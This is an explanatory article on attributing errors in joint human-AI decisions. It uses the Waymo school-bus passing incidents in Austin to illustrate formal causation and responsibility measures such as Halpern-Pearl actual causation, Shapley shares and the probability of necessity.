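# Forensic methods for attributing errors in joint human-AI decisions

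## What investigators ask when a person and a machine fail together

Attributing errors in joint human-AI decisions means working out what a person and an automated system each contributed to a bad outcome. A decision is joint when its outcome depends on both the person's act and the system's output. Accident investigators have long encountered such decisions in cockpits, and more recently in cars. Engineers now encounter them in software too, where AI programs do office and computing work while people monitor or approve it. The methods come from accident investigation, the theory of causation and software debugging, and they aim to explain how the error happened. That explanation can inform decisions about who is to blame and who must pay, but it cannot settle them.

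### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged signs that swing out from the side of a bus, were extended. An empty driverless Jaguar from the fleet of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached from the opposite direction.

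The fullest public account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

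The NTSB, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, released this account on 3 March 2026 as preliminary. The board gave the order of events and said it was still working out the probable cause, its formal statement of why an accident happened. Two days later the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the account under a headline that wrongly claimed the board had reached a conclusion, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). No final report has appeared. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, wrote when the inquiry opened in January 2026 that a final report would probably take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), which points to 2027 at the earliest.

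The worker's answer was wrong. But the NTSB's account leaves out which camera image the worker saw, how sharp it was, how long the worker saw it, and whether "not sure" was an available reply. It also leaves out whether the car's software had detected the flashing lights and, if so, why the car acted on a one-word reply instead. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) incorrectly describes the car as stopping behind the bus, when it was facing the other way. The car's position limits what its cameras could have shown the worker in Michigan.

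Accounts published so far give only the sequence of events, in which four cars drove past before the answer. The cars' movement may have misled the software, the worker, or both.

### One event and a pattern of events

The January event followed many similar ones. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. A media report led the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to open an inquiry on 17 October. In its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged the likelihood of earlier similar incidents "high".

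Austin's school district then reviewed video from its bus cameras and found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November 2025. An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that the bus drivers had reported nothing (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times, and that Waymo declined.

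Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the autumn events without mentioning a remote worker. The driving software included features to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

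Waymo tied 12 citations to this fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. So at least seven of the 19 Austin violations are not among them, and the district's count starts about a month before the faulty release was in broad use. The violations also continued after the fix. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB later added a 25 March 2026 event to its inquiry, as Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

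On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had counted happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. The query will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

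Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but the period after the fix was also longer. It covered most of one school year and the start of another, compared with about three months of school before the fix. That could happen even if the rate of incidents had dropped a good deal. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that NHTSA has kept its total confidential, and includes Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed to turn the count into a rate.

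The same figure would settle a dispute over how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that the company's cars are safer around school buses than people are (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). Koopman cites a rough calculation that their record on school-bus violations is perhaps ten times worse. The district mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations to drivers of all kinds over a period in which it counted 19 Waymo violations, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Nobody can tell whether 19 is high without knowing how often each group meets a school bus.

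An investigation of a single event and an investigation of a series can therefore find different causes, and both can be right. The obvious candidate for the 12 January event is a wrong answer from a remote worker in Michigan. For the incidents during much of the autumn, it is a change in prediction software. NHTSA has not named a cause for the incidents since November 2025. The fix may have been incomplete, a second fault may exist, remote workers may have given more wrong answers, or all three. The January event is not clear evidence that the fix failed, because the recalled fault made cars set off when they were "impeding" the bus, whereas this car stopped, sent a question, and moved after receiving a reply.

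Studying a single accident can also mislead because people look for whatever was unusual about it, such as a wrong answer. A design that lets one reply from a remote worker release a car is present on every trip, so it never looks unusual. It becomes apparent only when someone compares many events to find what they have in common.

### Forms of joint decision

Joint decisions differ in who acts last and in what the other party can do about it. In the simplest form, the machine advises and a person decides, as when a program suggests a diagnosis and a doctor accepts or rejects it. In another, the machine proposes a specific action and waits for a person to approve it. In a third, the machine acts continuously under the supervision of a person who must step in when it goes wrong. This was the arrangement when a test car struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, with an automated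 system under development driving and a safety driver aboard (NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*).

The Austin car belongs to a fourth form, in which the machine runs alone and requests human help when it meets something it cannot resolve. The engineering standard that the NTSB cites defines remote assistance as "information or advice" from a remote human to a driverless vehicle. By that definition, the worker advised and the software decided, which is the reverse of the doctor's case. But if the car always goes after a "No" and always waits after a "Yes", the worker's advice works as an approval. NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria either the driving system or remote assistance used to determine that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. The way to classify a joint decision is to find out what the machine would do after each possible human response, since the human's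 job title is a poor guide.

All four forms occur with AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a language model, works towards a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out, whereas a plain chatbot only writes replies. To act, the model writes a structured request called a tool call, such as "search this mailbox" or "delete this file". Ordinary software executes the request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. A trace is the ordered record of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results.

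If an AI agent asks a clerk for permission to delete a file and the clerk clicks "approve", the trace would record the request, the reply and the deletion in order. Waymo's logs should similarly record the question, the "No" and the car's departure. But a trace of the model's steps might not include what was on the clerk's screen.

### Error, cause, blame and liability

The phrase "human error" in the magazine's headline obscures several distinctions, including the one between an error and a failure. An error is an act, or a step in a program, that falls short of the standard for it. The worker's "No" was an error because the lights were flashing. A failure occurs when the system as a whole does not do what it must. The Texas Transportation Code required the car to remain stopped, and it did not. If the software had disregarded the "No" and kept the car waiting, there would have been an error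 but no failure. The recalled software, as Waymo described it, produced failures in which no person at the scene or at a remote desk had made a mistake.

A cause is something that made the difference between what happened and a stated alternative. The "No" was a cause of the passing if a "Yes" would have kept the car waiting until the stop arms folded in. That seems likely, but so far it is inferred from timing. Causal contribution is the degree to which an outcome depended on one party's act, given everything else that happened. Waymo's software contributed to the January event by referring the question to a person and then acting on the reply, even if the reply was the only error. Formal tests of causation make both notions exact.

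Blame is a moral judgement about a person or an organisation, and it depends on what they knew and could reasonably have done. A worker who had two seconds with a blurred image would have caused the passing as much as one who never looked at the screen, but would deserve much less blame. Legal liability differs from both causation and blame because the law can place it on someone who made no mistake. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* explains that, under the city ordinance, the notice of violation is mailed to the vehicle's registered owner, which for these cars is Waymo LLC. Waymo receives the notice whether the software erred, the worker erred, or neither did.

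### The three questions

Investigators of a joint decision have to find out what happened, what would have happened otherwise, and what should change. Each question requires its own kind of evidence.

To answer the first question, investigators need records from both the person and the machine. NHTSA's letter to Waymo of 3 December 2025 shows how extensive these records can be. For each incident, the regulator asked for the software version, the time at which the system requested help, all video of the remote worker's involvement, and video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it. It also asked for a reconstruction that sets the video beside the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go, with a brief explanation of the system's decision. A camera on the bus can establish that the car went past, but only the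 company's records can show what the software computed and what the worker had on the screen.

The second question needs a contrast case, a specific alternative to compare the act with, and the answer depends on which alternative investigators choose. If they compare the worker's "No" with a "Yes", the worker's act probably made the difference. If they compare the car's request for help with a rule that it must wait until the stop arms fold in, whatever anyone replies, the design made the difference. They could also compare the Waymo with an ordinary driver in the same lane, but five human drivers passed that bus on the same morning, so an ordinary driver may not have done better.

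The answers to the other two questions do not by themselves determine what should change. Retraining one worker would address one route to the failure. Keeping the cars away at school times, as the district had asked, would have prevented the January event whichever explanation proves right, but the service would have had to stop twice a day. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email of 24 November 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to.

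Koopman adds questions that can't be answered from a single event, such as when a company should take its cars off the road and how outsiders can know that a fix has worked. He also asks whether the fault was old or new. If it was old, the company had missed it or left it alone, but if it was new, it got through the company's checks, and the millions of safe miles driven on earlier software were no evidence about the version on the road. Waymo says the fault in the recall was new. By its account, earlier software already had the features that keep cars out of a bus's way, and the trouble began with the August release. It is still not known whether the incidents after the fix came from an old fault or a new one.

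## How much each party contributed to the harm

The simplest test of whether an act caused a harm, which lawyers call the but-for test, counts the act as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Two invented cases show where the test works and where it fails.

In the deletion case, an AI agent wrongly proposes deleting a client's folder, and the clerk who should check the proposal approves it without reading it. The deletion happens only because both make a mistake. In the leak case, an AI agent posts a confidential file on a public web page at the same moment as a clerk emails it to an outside mailing list. Either mistake alone is enough to leak the file.

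Both mistakes in the deletion case pass the but-for test. Without the wrong proposal, the clerk would have had nothing to approve, and a clerk who read the proposal would have refused it. Neither mistake in the leak case passes, because the agent's post and the email would each have given the file away without the other. The test therefore identifies two causes of the deletion but none of the leak. Joseph Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) presents the same pair of cases with a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. In one version the forest burns only if both happen, and in the other either one is enough.

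### Computing the alternative

When there are only two mistakes and one harm, people can work out in their heads what would have happened otherwise. A real event has too many parts for that, so investigators need a written model of how each part produced the next. A structural causal model is a set of equations, each showing how one variable's value depends on the others. Some values, such as the weather or which worker was on shift, come from outside the model. To find out what would have happened if the clerk had read the proposal, the investigator replaces the equation for the clerk's act with "read it" and solves the rest again. This can change only what came after the clerk's act.

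Let $M = 1$ if the machine erred, $H = 1$ if the human erred and $Y = 1$ if the harm occurred. In the deletion case, $Y = \min(M, H)$, and in the leak case, $Y = \max(M, H)$. In both cases, $M = H = Y = 1$. The machine's error passes the but-for test if setting $M$ to 0, written $[M \leftarrow 0]$, makes $Y = 0$. It passes in the deletion case, since $\min(0, 1) = 0$, but not in the leak case, since $\max(0, 1) = 1$.

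Each party's contribution is harder to determine when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a remote worker misreads 20% of blurred images and 10% of sharp ones, and has just misread a blurred one. If blurring never prevents an error the worker would otherwise make, the probability that the worker would also have misread a sharp version is 50%. If the two kinds of error are independent, it is 10%. Both assumptions fit the error rates perfectly, so more data on error rates cannot distinguish between them. Any calculation about a single past event involving chance rests on an assumption of this kind, and an investigator should state it.

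### Actual causes

If two careless acts leak a file, it seems wrong to say that neither caused the leak. Halpern and Judea Pearl, who did much to develop structural causal models, repaired the but-for test by applying it while holding some other facts fixed. Anything that passes the revised test is an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event, whereas "smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim.

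In a standard example of actual causation, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, and her throw fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because there is no fact about the event we could hold fixed that would make the shattering depend on his throw.

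Halpern's 2015 version has three conditions. The act and the harm both happened. There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, with those variables frozen at the values they really had, changing the act removes the harm. And the cause contains nothing superfluous, which stops "dropping a match and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a fire. In symbols, the middle condition for an act $X = x$ is that some alternative $x'$ and some set of variables $W$, with actual values $w$, give

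$$[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\ Y = 0.$$

Earlier versions of the definition, from 2001 and 2005, also let the investigator give the other variables values they never had, within limits. Under those versions the agent's post is a cause of the leak by itself, because it would have been decisive if the clerk had not sent the email. Under the 2015 version the investigator cannot remove the clerk's email when testing the agent's post, so the cause is the two mistakes together, and each is part of it. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the most anyone can show is that a definition is useful.

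Lawyers have their own repair, Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Both mistakes in the leak case are causes under this test. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gave conditions under which a version of the test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition. Those conditions hold in all the examples he and Pearl had used.

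The school bus in Austin may be a case like Suzy's. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the recalled defect could also make a stopped car start moving. Nobody has shown that the defect was still present in January and would have moved the car a few seconds later whatever the worker replied. If so, the worker's "No" would fail the but-for test, but it would still be an actual cause if it released the car before the defect could, just as Suzy's rock arrived before Billy's. To tell whether the "No" or the defect released the car, investigators need a log of which part of the software did so, because video would look the same either way.

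### Degrees and shares

Actual causation is all or nothing, and investigators often want to know how much. In 2004 Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a degree of responsibility. Count the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the act became decisive, and call it $k$. The degree is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

or 0 if the act is not a cause. Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so $k = 0$ and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so the degree is 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, points to evidence that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

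The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint result among the players who produced it. Imagine the errors arriving one at a time. Note how much harm each adds when it arrives, repeat this for every possible order of arrival, and average. If $v(S)$ is the harm when only the parties in the set $S$ err and everyone else acts correctly, then party $j$'s share among $n$ parties is

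$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all parties, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $j$. With one machine and one human, there are two orders. In the deletion case, the first error to arrive adds nothing and the second adds the whole harm, so each averages 1/2. In the leak case, the first adds the whole harm and the second adds nothing, so each again averages 1/2.

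| | Deletion (harm needs both errors) | Leak (either error is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | both pass | neither passes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley share | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The bottom row is the least useful for deciding what to repair. Correcting one party would have prevented the deletion, but preventing the leak required correcting both. The degree of responsibility reflects this difference, while the Shapley share doesn't. However, degrees of responsibility don't add up to 1 (eleven voters with 1/6 each make 11/6), so nobody can use them to divide the cost of the harm between the parties.

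The degree also does not reflect how many routes to the harm involve a party. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) gives an example with three parties in which one belongs to both of the pairs that carry responsibility, yet all three get 1/2. The same happens in a variant of the leak case where the file gets out if the agent posts it or if two clerks both sign it off, and all three make their mistake. Each has degree 1/2, but the Shapley shares are 2/3 for the agent and 1/6 for each clerk, which fits the fact that the agent could have leaked the file alone and neither clerk could. The paper adds that the degree can be compared across events, whereas a Shapley-based value compares the parties within one event.

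### The choice of contrast case

All of these measures require a definition of "acted correctly". The Shapley formula uses a value for the harm that would have occurred without a party's error, and that value depends on what the party is assumed to have done instead.

On East Oltorf Street, the worker's reply could have been different, and so could the design, which, according to the NTSB, let a reply release the car while the bus still had its stop arms extended. Suppose that a "Yes" would have kept the car waiting and, purely for illustration, that the image was so poor that any competent worker would have answered "No".

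| Contrast for the worker's "No" | Contrast for the car's design | Worker's share | Design's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a "Yes" | a car that waits until the arms fold in, whatever the reply | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a competent colleague's reply to the same image | a car that waits until the arms fold in, whatever the reply | 0 | 1 |
| a "Yes" | another Waymo with the same design | 1 | 0 |

The event is the same in all three rows. A newspaper could use them to report that the worker was half the cause, no cause or the whole cause, and each report would be arithmetically correct.

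An investigator looking for a neutral contrast might use whatever is normal. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, adds normality to the definition of causation because normality is well known to affect which causes people name. But "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the two differed in Austin, where the Waymo broke the law while doing what the drivers around it did.

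Another way to measure contribution is to look for the smallest change that would have prevented the harm. This method is biased against people, even though it looks objective. Changing one word from a remote worker will nearly always look smaller than redesigning a fleet's software, so investigators using this method would keep attributing the harm to the last person involved.

The choice of variables raises the same problem. In the leak case, suppose an investigator adds a variable for whether the file got out by email alone. Its value is false, because the agent also posted the file. If the investigator holds that fact fixed, removing the agent's post removes the leak, so under Halpern's 2015 definition the post becomes a full cause and the clerk's email is no longer part of any cause. Halpern shows the same effect in his forest fire example and defends it, arguing that a model's variables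 reflect what the modeller cares about. That may be acceptable in philosophy, but in an investigation it means a party can gain or lose responsibility depending on whether the investigator gives its route to the harm a separate variable.

No contrast is neutral, but some suit a given purpose better than others. Someone trying to prevent the next event should compare each act with a change that somebody could make, while someone judging conduct should compare it with what the party ought to have done, given what it knew. Either way, the finding should state the alternative, for example that the worker's "No", rather than a "Yes", made the difference. A result that holds under every reasonable contrast deserves much more confidence than one that holds under only one.

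### Rules for human-AI systems

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) choose their baseline in advance: a person makes every decision. They compare it with a system in which an AI decides alone when it is confident and passes the case to a person when it isn't. The system's blameworthiness is the amount by which it raises the probability of a bad outcome over the baseline, with a discount for any saving in cost.

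One way to attribute responsibility for a single bad outcome is to ask whether the person working alone would have made the same error. If not, the outcome was avoidable, and the AI and whoever designed the mechanism for flagging cases are responsible. If so, the outcome was inevitable, and responsibility depends on whether the AI flagged the case. The person who decided is responsible if it did, and the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism are responsible if it did not.

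A test of these attribution rules used a public collection of 5,863 chest X-rays, with a weaker image model as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. The combined system's F1 score, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, was 0.831, compared with 0.896 for the stand-in doctor alone. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. The rules assign the first two groups, 156 errors in total, to the AI and the flagging design, and the remaining 2 to the stand-in doctor.

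More than half of those 156 are errors that flagging would not have prevented. Qi and colleagues concede that flagging has no causal effect on such outcomes, but they still assign responsibility because they hold that a responsible AI should always consider whether asking a person might help.

In each of these cases, the AI gave a wrong diagnosis and failed to ask the doctor, and the rule does not separate the two. The wrong diagnosis passes the but-for test, because the AI decided alone and a correct diagnosis would have led to the correct outcome. The failure to ask does not pass, because the doctor would have got it wrong too. The AI's causal contribution from not asking is therefore zero, just as a doctor's contribution from skipping a test is zero if the test would have come back negative.

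It makes more sense as a claim about conduct. The AI could not know which of its errors a doctor would have caught, and asking would have prevented 73 of the 156, or 47%. Chockler and Halpern measure this separately as the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew. Their example is a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired them has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10. An AI that fails to flag a hopeless case is like a marksman with blanks, who has some blame but no responsibility. Qi and colleagues have found a fault in the flagging mechanism that is worth fixing, but it did not contribute to the harm in the 83 hopeless cases.

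Their rules also don't cover errors that are both flagged and avoidable. They treat every flagged error as inevitable, on the assumption that a person who receives a case from the AI decides it as they would have alone. But in their own diagram, the person sees the AI's output before deciding, and that output could mislead them into an error they would otherwise have avoided. The Austin car asked for help, so the error there was flagged. If a person looking at the street without the software's question would have seen the flashing lights, the error was also avoidable, so the rules don't cover it.

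### When each party responds to the other

In the cases so far, each party has acted once. But a doctor and a program treating a patient over several days take turns and respond to each other, and neither has complete information. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the definitions to this setting. These processes are a standard model in which several agents act step by step, each with only a partial view of the situation, while chance affects what happens next.

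Suppose a bodyguard expects a poisoning and puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the poison had stayed in the wine and the antidote had been there too. But if the bodyguard had protected the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard never had any control over the outcome. The same would be true of a clerk who locks one folder against an AI agent that will find another way in.

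Triantafyllou and colleagues change the definition in two ways. First, the cause and the frozen facts together may contain nothing unnecessary. This clears the bodyguard, because changing the assassin's act would have been enough. Second, an act can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when acting in the alternative scenario as it had in reality.

They also correct an odd feature of the degree of responsibility, which is that greater determination can lower it. An assassin who poisons the water and would never have tried again gets degree 1. One who would have tried again had the first attempt not happened gets only 1/2, because two things must now change to save the victim. Their method gives 1 in both cases. This matters for AI agents that retry failed steps, because under the uncorrected formula a more persistent agent could look less responsible.

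Researchers simulated a card game between two teams of two to see how often such problems arise. In half of the games where a team makes 12 moves, Halpern's definition wrongly counted at least two moves as parts of causes. The largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility from correcting this kind of fault was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method. The calculations assumed full knowledge of each player's strategy and of every chance event, which no accident investigator has. Even so, one five-round game that ended in a draw had 19 different minimal sets of changes that would have turned it into a win, so an investigator who finds one cause of the outcome of a long interaction should expect there to be others.

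Later work measures the part of an action's effect that passes through the other party's responses. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) simulate an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override them. Suppose the patient would have lived if the AI had recommended a different drug. The drug may have been better, or the different recommendation may have prompted the clinician to step in. To separate these possibilities, they work out what the clinician would have done after the other recommendation, then rerun the original case with those responses while keeping the AI's actions unchanged. The resulting change in the outcome is the effect that passes through the clinician.

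The effect through the clinician's responses was often large. The researchers looked at recommendations that, if changed, would have raised the probability of success by at least 80 percentage points. With the clinician's trust in the AI set at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to 40% of these recommendations had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician's responses alone. An investigator who computed only the total effect would have attributed all of it to the AI's advice. However, the clinician here is a program, and the estimates need an assumption about chance like the one in the blurred-image example. In a separate test with a known true model, a wrong version of that assumption could make the estimates much worse, although the sepsis results held up under several versions.

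In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide the total effect of a decision into parts. In their example, a simulated patient's treatment failed after the clinician accepted the AI's choice of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden the AI and chosen a drug that raises blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. Of that effect, 54.4% would have come through the patient's condition and 45.6% through the later actions of the AI and the clinician. They use the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between the AI and the clinician. They suggest that the clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision if the clinician could not have been expected to foresee the AI's later responses.

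### Whether percentages mean anything

A figure like 73.5% looks like a measurement. Juries also produce percentages of fault, and newspapers like them. But there is an argument that percentage shares of causation are meaningless whenever the parties' contributions interact:

1. A percentage share describes an event only if each party produced an amount of harm of its own, so that removing its error would remove exactly that amount.
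2. Errors interact when the harm that one of them adds depends on whether the other is present.
3. When errors interact in this way, at least part of the harm belongs to neither party alone.
4. Any percentages must then come from a rule for dividing that part, and the facts of the event do not determine the rule.
5. So the percentages describe the rule and not the event.

The argument leaves some percentages alone. If two ships spill 70 and 30 tonnes of oil and the damage rises in proportion to the oil, then 70% is a fact about the spill. Joint decisions are different. With one machine and one human, any pattern of harm that starts from zero fits the equation

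$$Y = bM + cH + dMH,$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the harm that each error does alone and $d$ is the interaction. In the deletion case $b$ and $c$ are 0 and $d$ is 1, so the whole harm is interaction. In the leak case $b$ and $c$ are 1 and $d$ is −1. The Shapley value gives the machine $b + d/2$ and the human $c + d/2$. It splits the interaction down the middle, which is why two such different events both came out at one half each. Interaction was large in the sepsis simulation too, where Triantafyllou and colleagues found that the separate effects through the clinician and the AI could miss their joint effect by up to 95%.

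The best reply is to reject the fourth premise, because splitting the interaction equally is not arbitrary. In 1985 the economist Peyton Young proved that the Shapley value is the only method that meets a short list of conditions, which Triantafyllou and colleagues carry over to their setting. The shares must add up to the total. A party that contributes nothing must get nothing, and parties that contribute equally must get equal shares. Each share must depend only on what that party adds, and must never fall when that amount rises. Anyone who wants a different split has to say which of these conditions to give up.

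This is a good reply, but it depends on the assumption that shares must add up to the total, which the first premise puts in doubt. That condition makes sense for a bill, which somebody has to pay in full, but causation doesn't require it, and the degree of responsibility is defined without it. The theorem also takes the contrast cases as given, and the school bus shares ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which cases were chosen. People can therefore use Young's result to divide a harm once they have decided to divide it and agreed on the contrasts. This makes percentages reasonable for sharing costs, but they describe poorly how an accident happened.

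A better machine would have prevented all of the harm in the deletion case and none of it in the leak case, but a reader may take "the machine's share was 50%" to mean that it would have halved the harm. An investigator who wants a number can instead report how much of the harm would have been avoided if one party had acted differently and the other had not. This figure is 100% for each party in the deletion case and 0% for each in the leak case, since the two parties' figures need not add up to 100%.

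## When the machine induces the human's error

The calculations so far treat the machine's error and the human's error as separate events, but the machine's output often causes the human's error. In the deletion case, for example, the agent might label the folder "unused, safe to delete", and the clerk might approve the deletion because of the label. An investigator who lists two errors here is correct, but may miss that the first led to the second.

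### Automation bias and what resembles it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output over other evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of error this bias leads to. In a commission error, a person adopts wrong output without examining it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

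A log entry that reads "approved" may reflect automation bias, but it could also have other explanations, including reasonable reliance. If the agent's label is right 99 times in 100 and checking a folder takes an hour, a clerk can reasonably trust the label, even though the clerk will occasionally delete something important. This reliance becomes automation bias if the clerk can see contrary evidence, such as a file edited that morning, and still goes by the label.

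The clerk may also have been looking at a phone and would have approved anything. This is inattention, but the machine can contribute to it, because people who work beside a machine that is nearly always right learn to stop checking it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), traced both complacency about automation and biased decisions to how people allocate attention.

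Or the clerk may have seen that the folder was in use but been unable to refuse, perhaps because a manager overrules every refusal. In that case the clerk did not misjudge anything, and training on the dangers of trusting computers would not help.

A finding of automation bias is a claim about how a person reasoned. Whether the machine's output caused the error is a separate question, because even reasonable reliance can lead a person into an error they would otherwise have avoided.

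### Would this person have erred anyway?

Nobody can observe what a person would have done without the machine's output, so the answer has to be a probability. Judea Pearl introduced the probability of necessity for this purpose in 1999, as *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) recounts. Among people who received wrong advice and erred, it is the share who would not have erred without the advice. Let $x$ stand for wrong advice, $x'$ for no advice, $y$ for an error and $y'$ for no error. Then

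$$\mathrm{PN} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y),$$

where $y'_{x'}$ means that the person would have avoided the error if there had been no advice.

Suppose reviewers err in 20% of cases alone and in 60% after wrong advice, and that they receive the wrong advice as if at random. Of 100 reviewers given wrong advice, 60 err, and about 20 of the 100 would have erred alone. If those 20 are all among the 60, the advice caused the other 40 errors, or two thirds of the total. But wrong advice can also prevent an error, for example when a suggestion is so absurd that a careless reviewer stops and checks. If it prevented all 20 errors this way, it caused all 60 that occurred. The probability of necessity, which is the probability that a reviewer who erred after wrong advice would not have erred alone, is therefore between two thirds and 1.

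Jin Tian and Pearl worked out the general limits, which *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) restates for experiments combined with everyday data. When people receive the advice at random, the limits reduce to

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}\right) \le \mathrm{PN} \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the error rate alone and $p_1$ is the error rate after wrong advice. If wrong advice never prevents an error, the lower limit is the exact answer.

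A log of one case cannot narrow this range. It shows that the reviewer received wrong advice and erred, but both are already part of the definition. The reviewer judged the case once, with the advice, so there is no record of what the same reviewer would have decided without it. More logs of the same kind would not help, just as more data on error rates could not settle the blurred-image example.

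Data on similar people can help. Suppose half the reviewers are senior and never err alone, the juniors err alone in 40% of cases, and both groups err in 60% after wrong advice. The overall error rates are still 20% alone and 60% after wrong advice. If a senior erred after wrong advice, the advice was certainly the cause. For a junior who did, the probability that the advice was the cause is between one third and 1.

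Machines tend to go wrong on hard cases, many of which people also find hard, so the assumption that wrong advice arrives as if at random often fails. If reviewers working alone would have erred in 50% of the cases where the machine was wrong, the advice caused between 17% and 83% of the errors. An investigator who instead used their overall solo error rate of 20% could badly overstate the machine's part.

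Courts have used a simpler rule. In a 2004 case about silicone breast implants, a federal court in California required evidence that the implants had at least doubled the risk of disease before accepting that they had caused a particular woman's illness. If an exposure doubles the risk, the probability that it caused a given case is at least one half. But a smaller increase does not show that the exposure was probably harmless. If wrong advice raised the error rate from 20% to 30%, the probability that it caused a given error could be anywhere from one third to 1.

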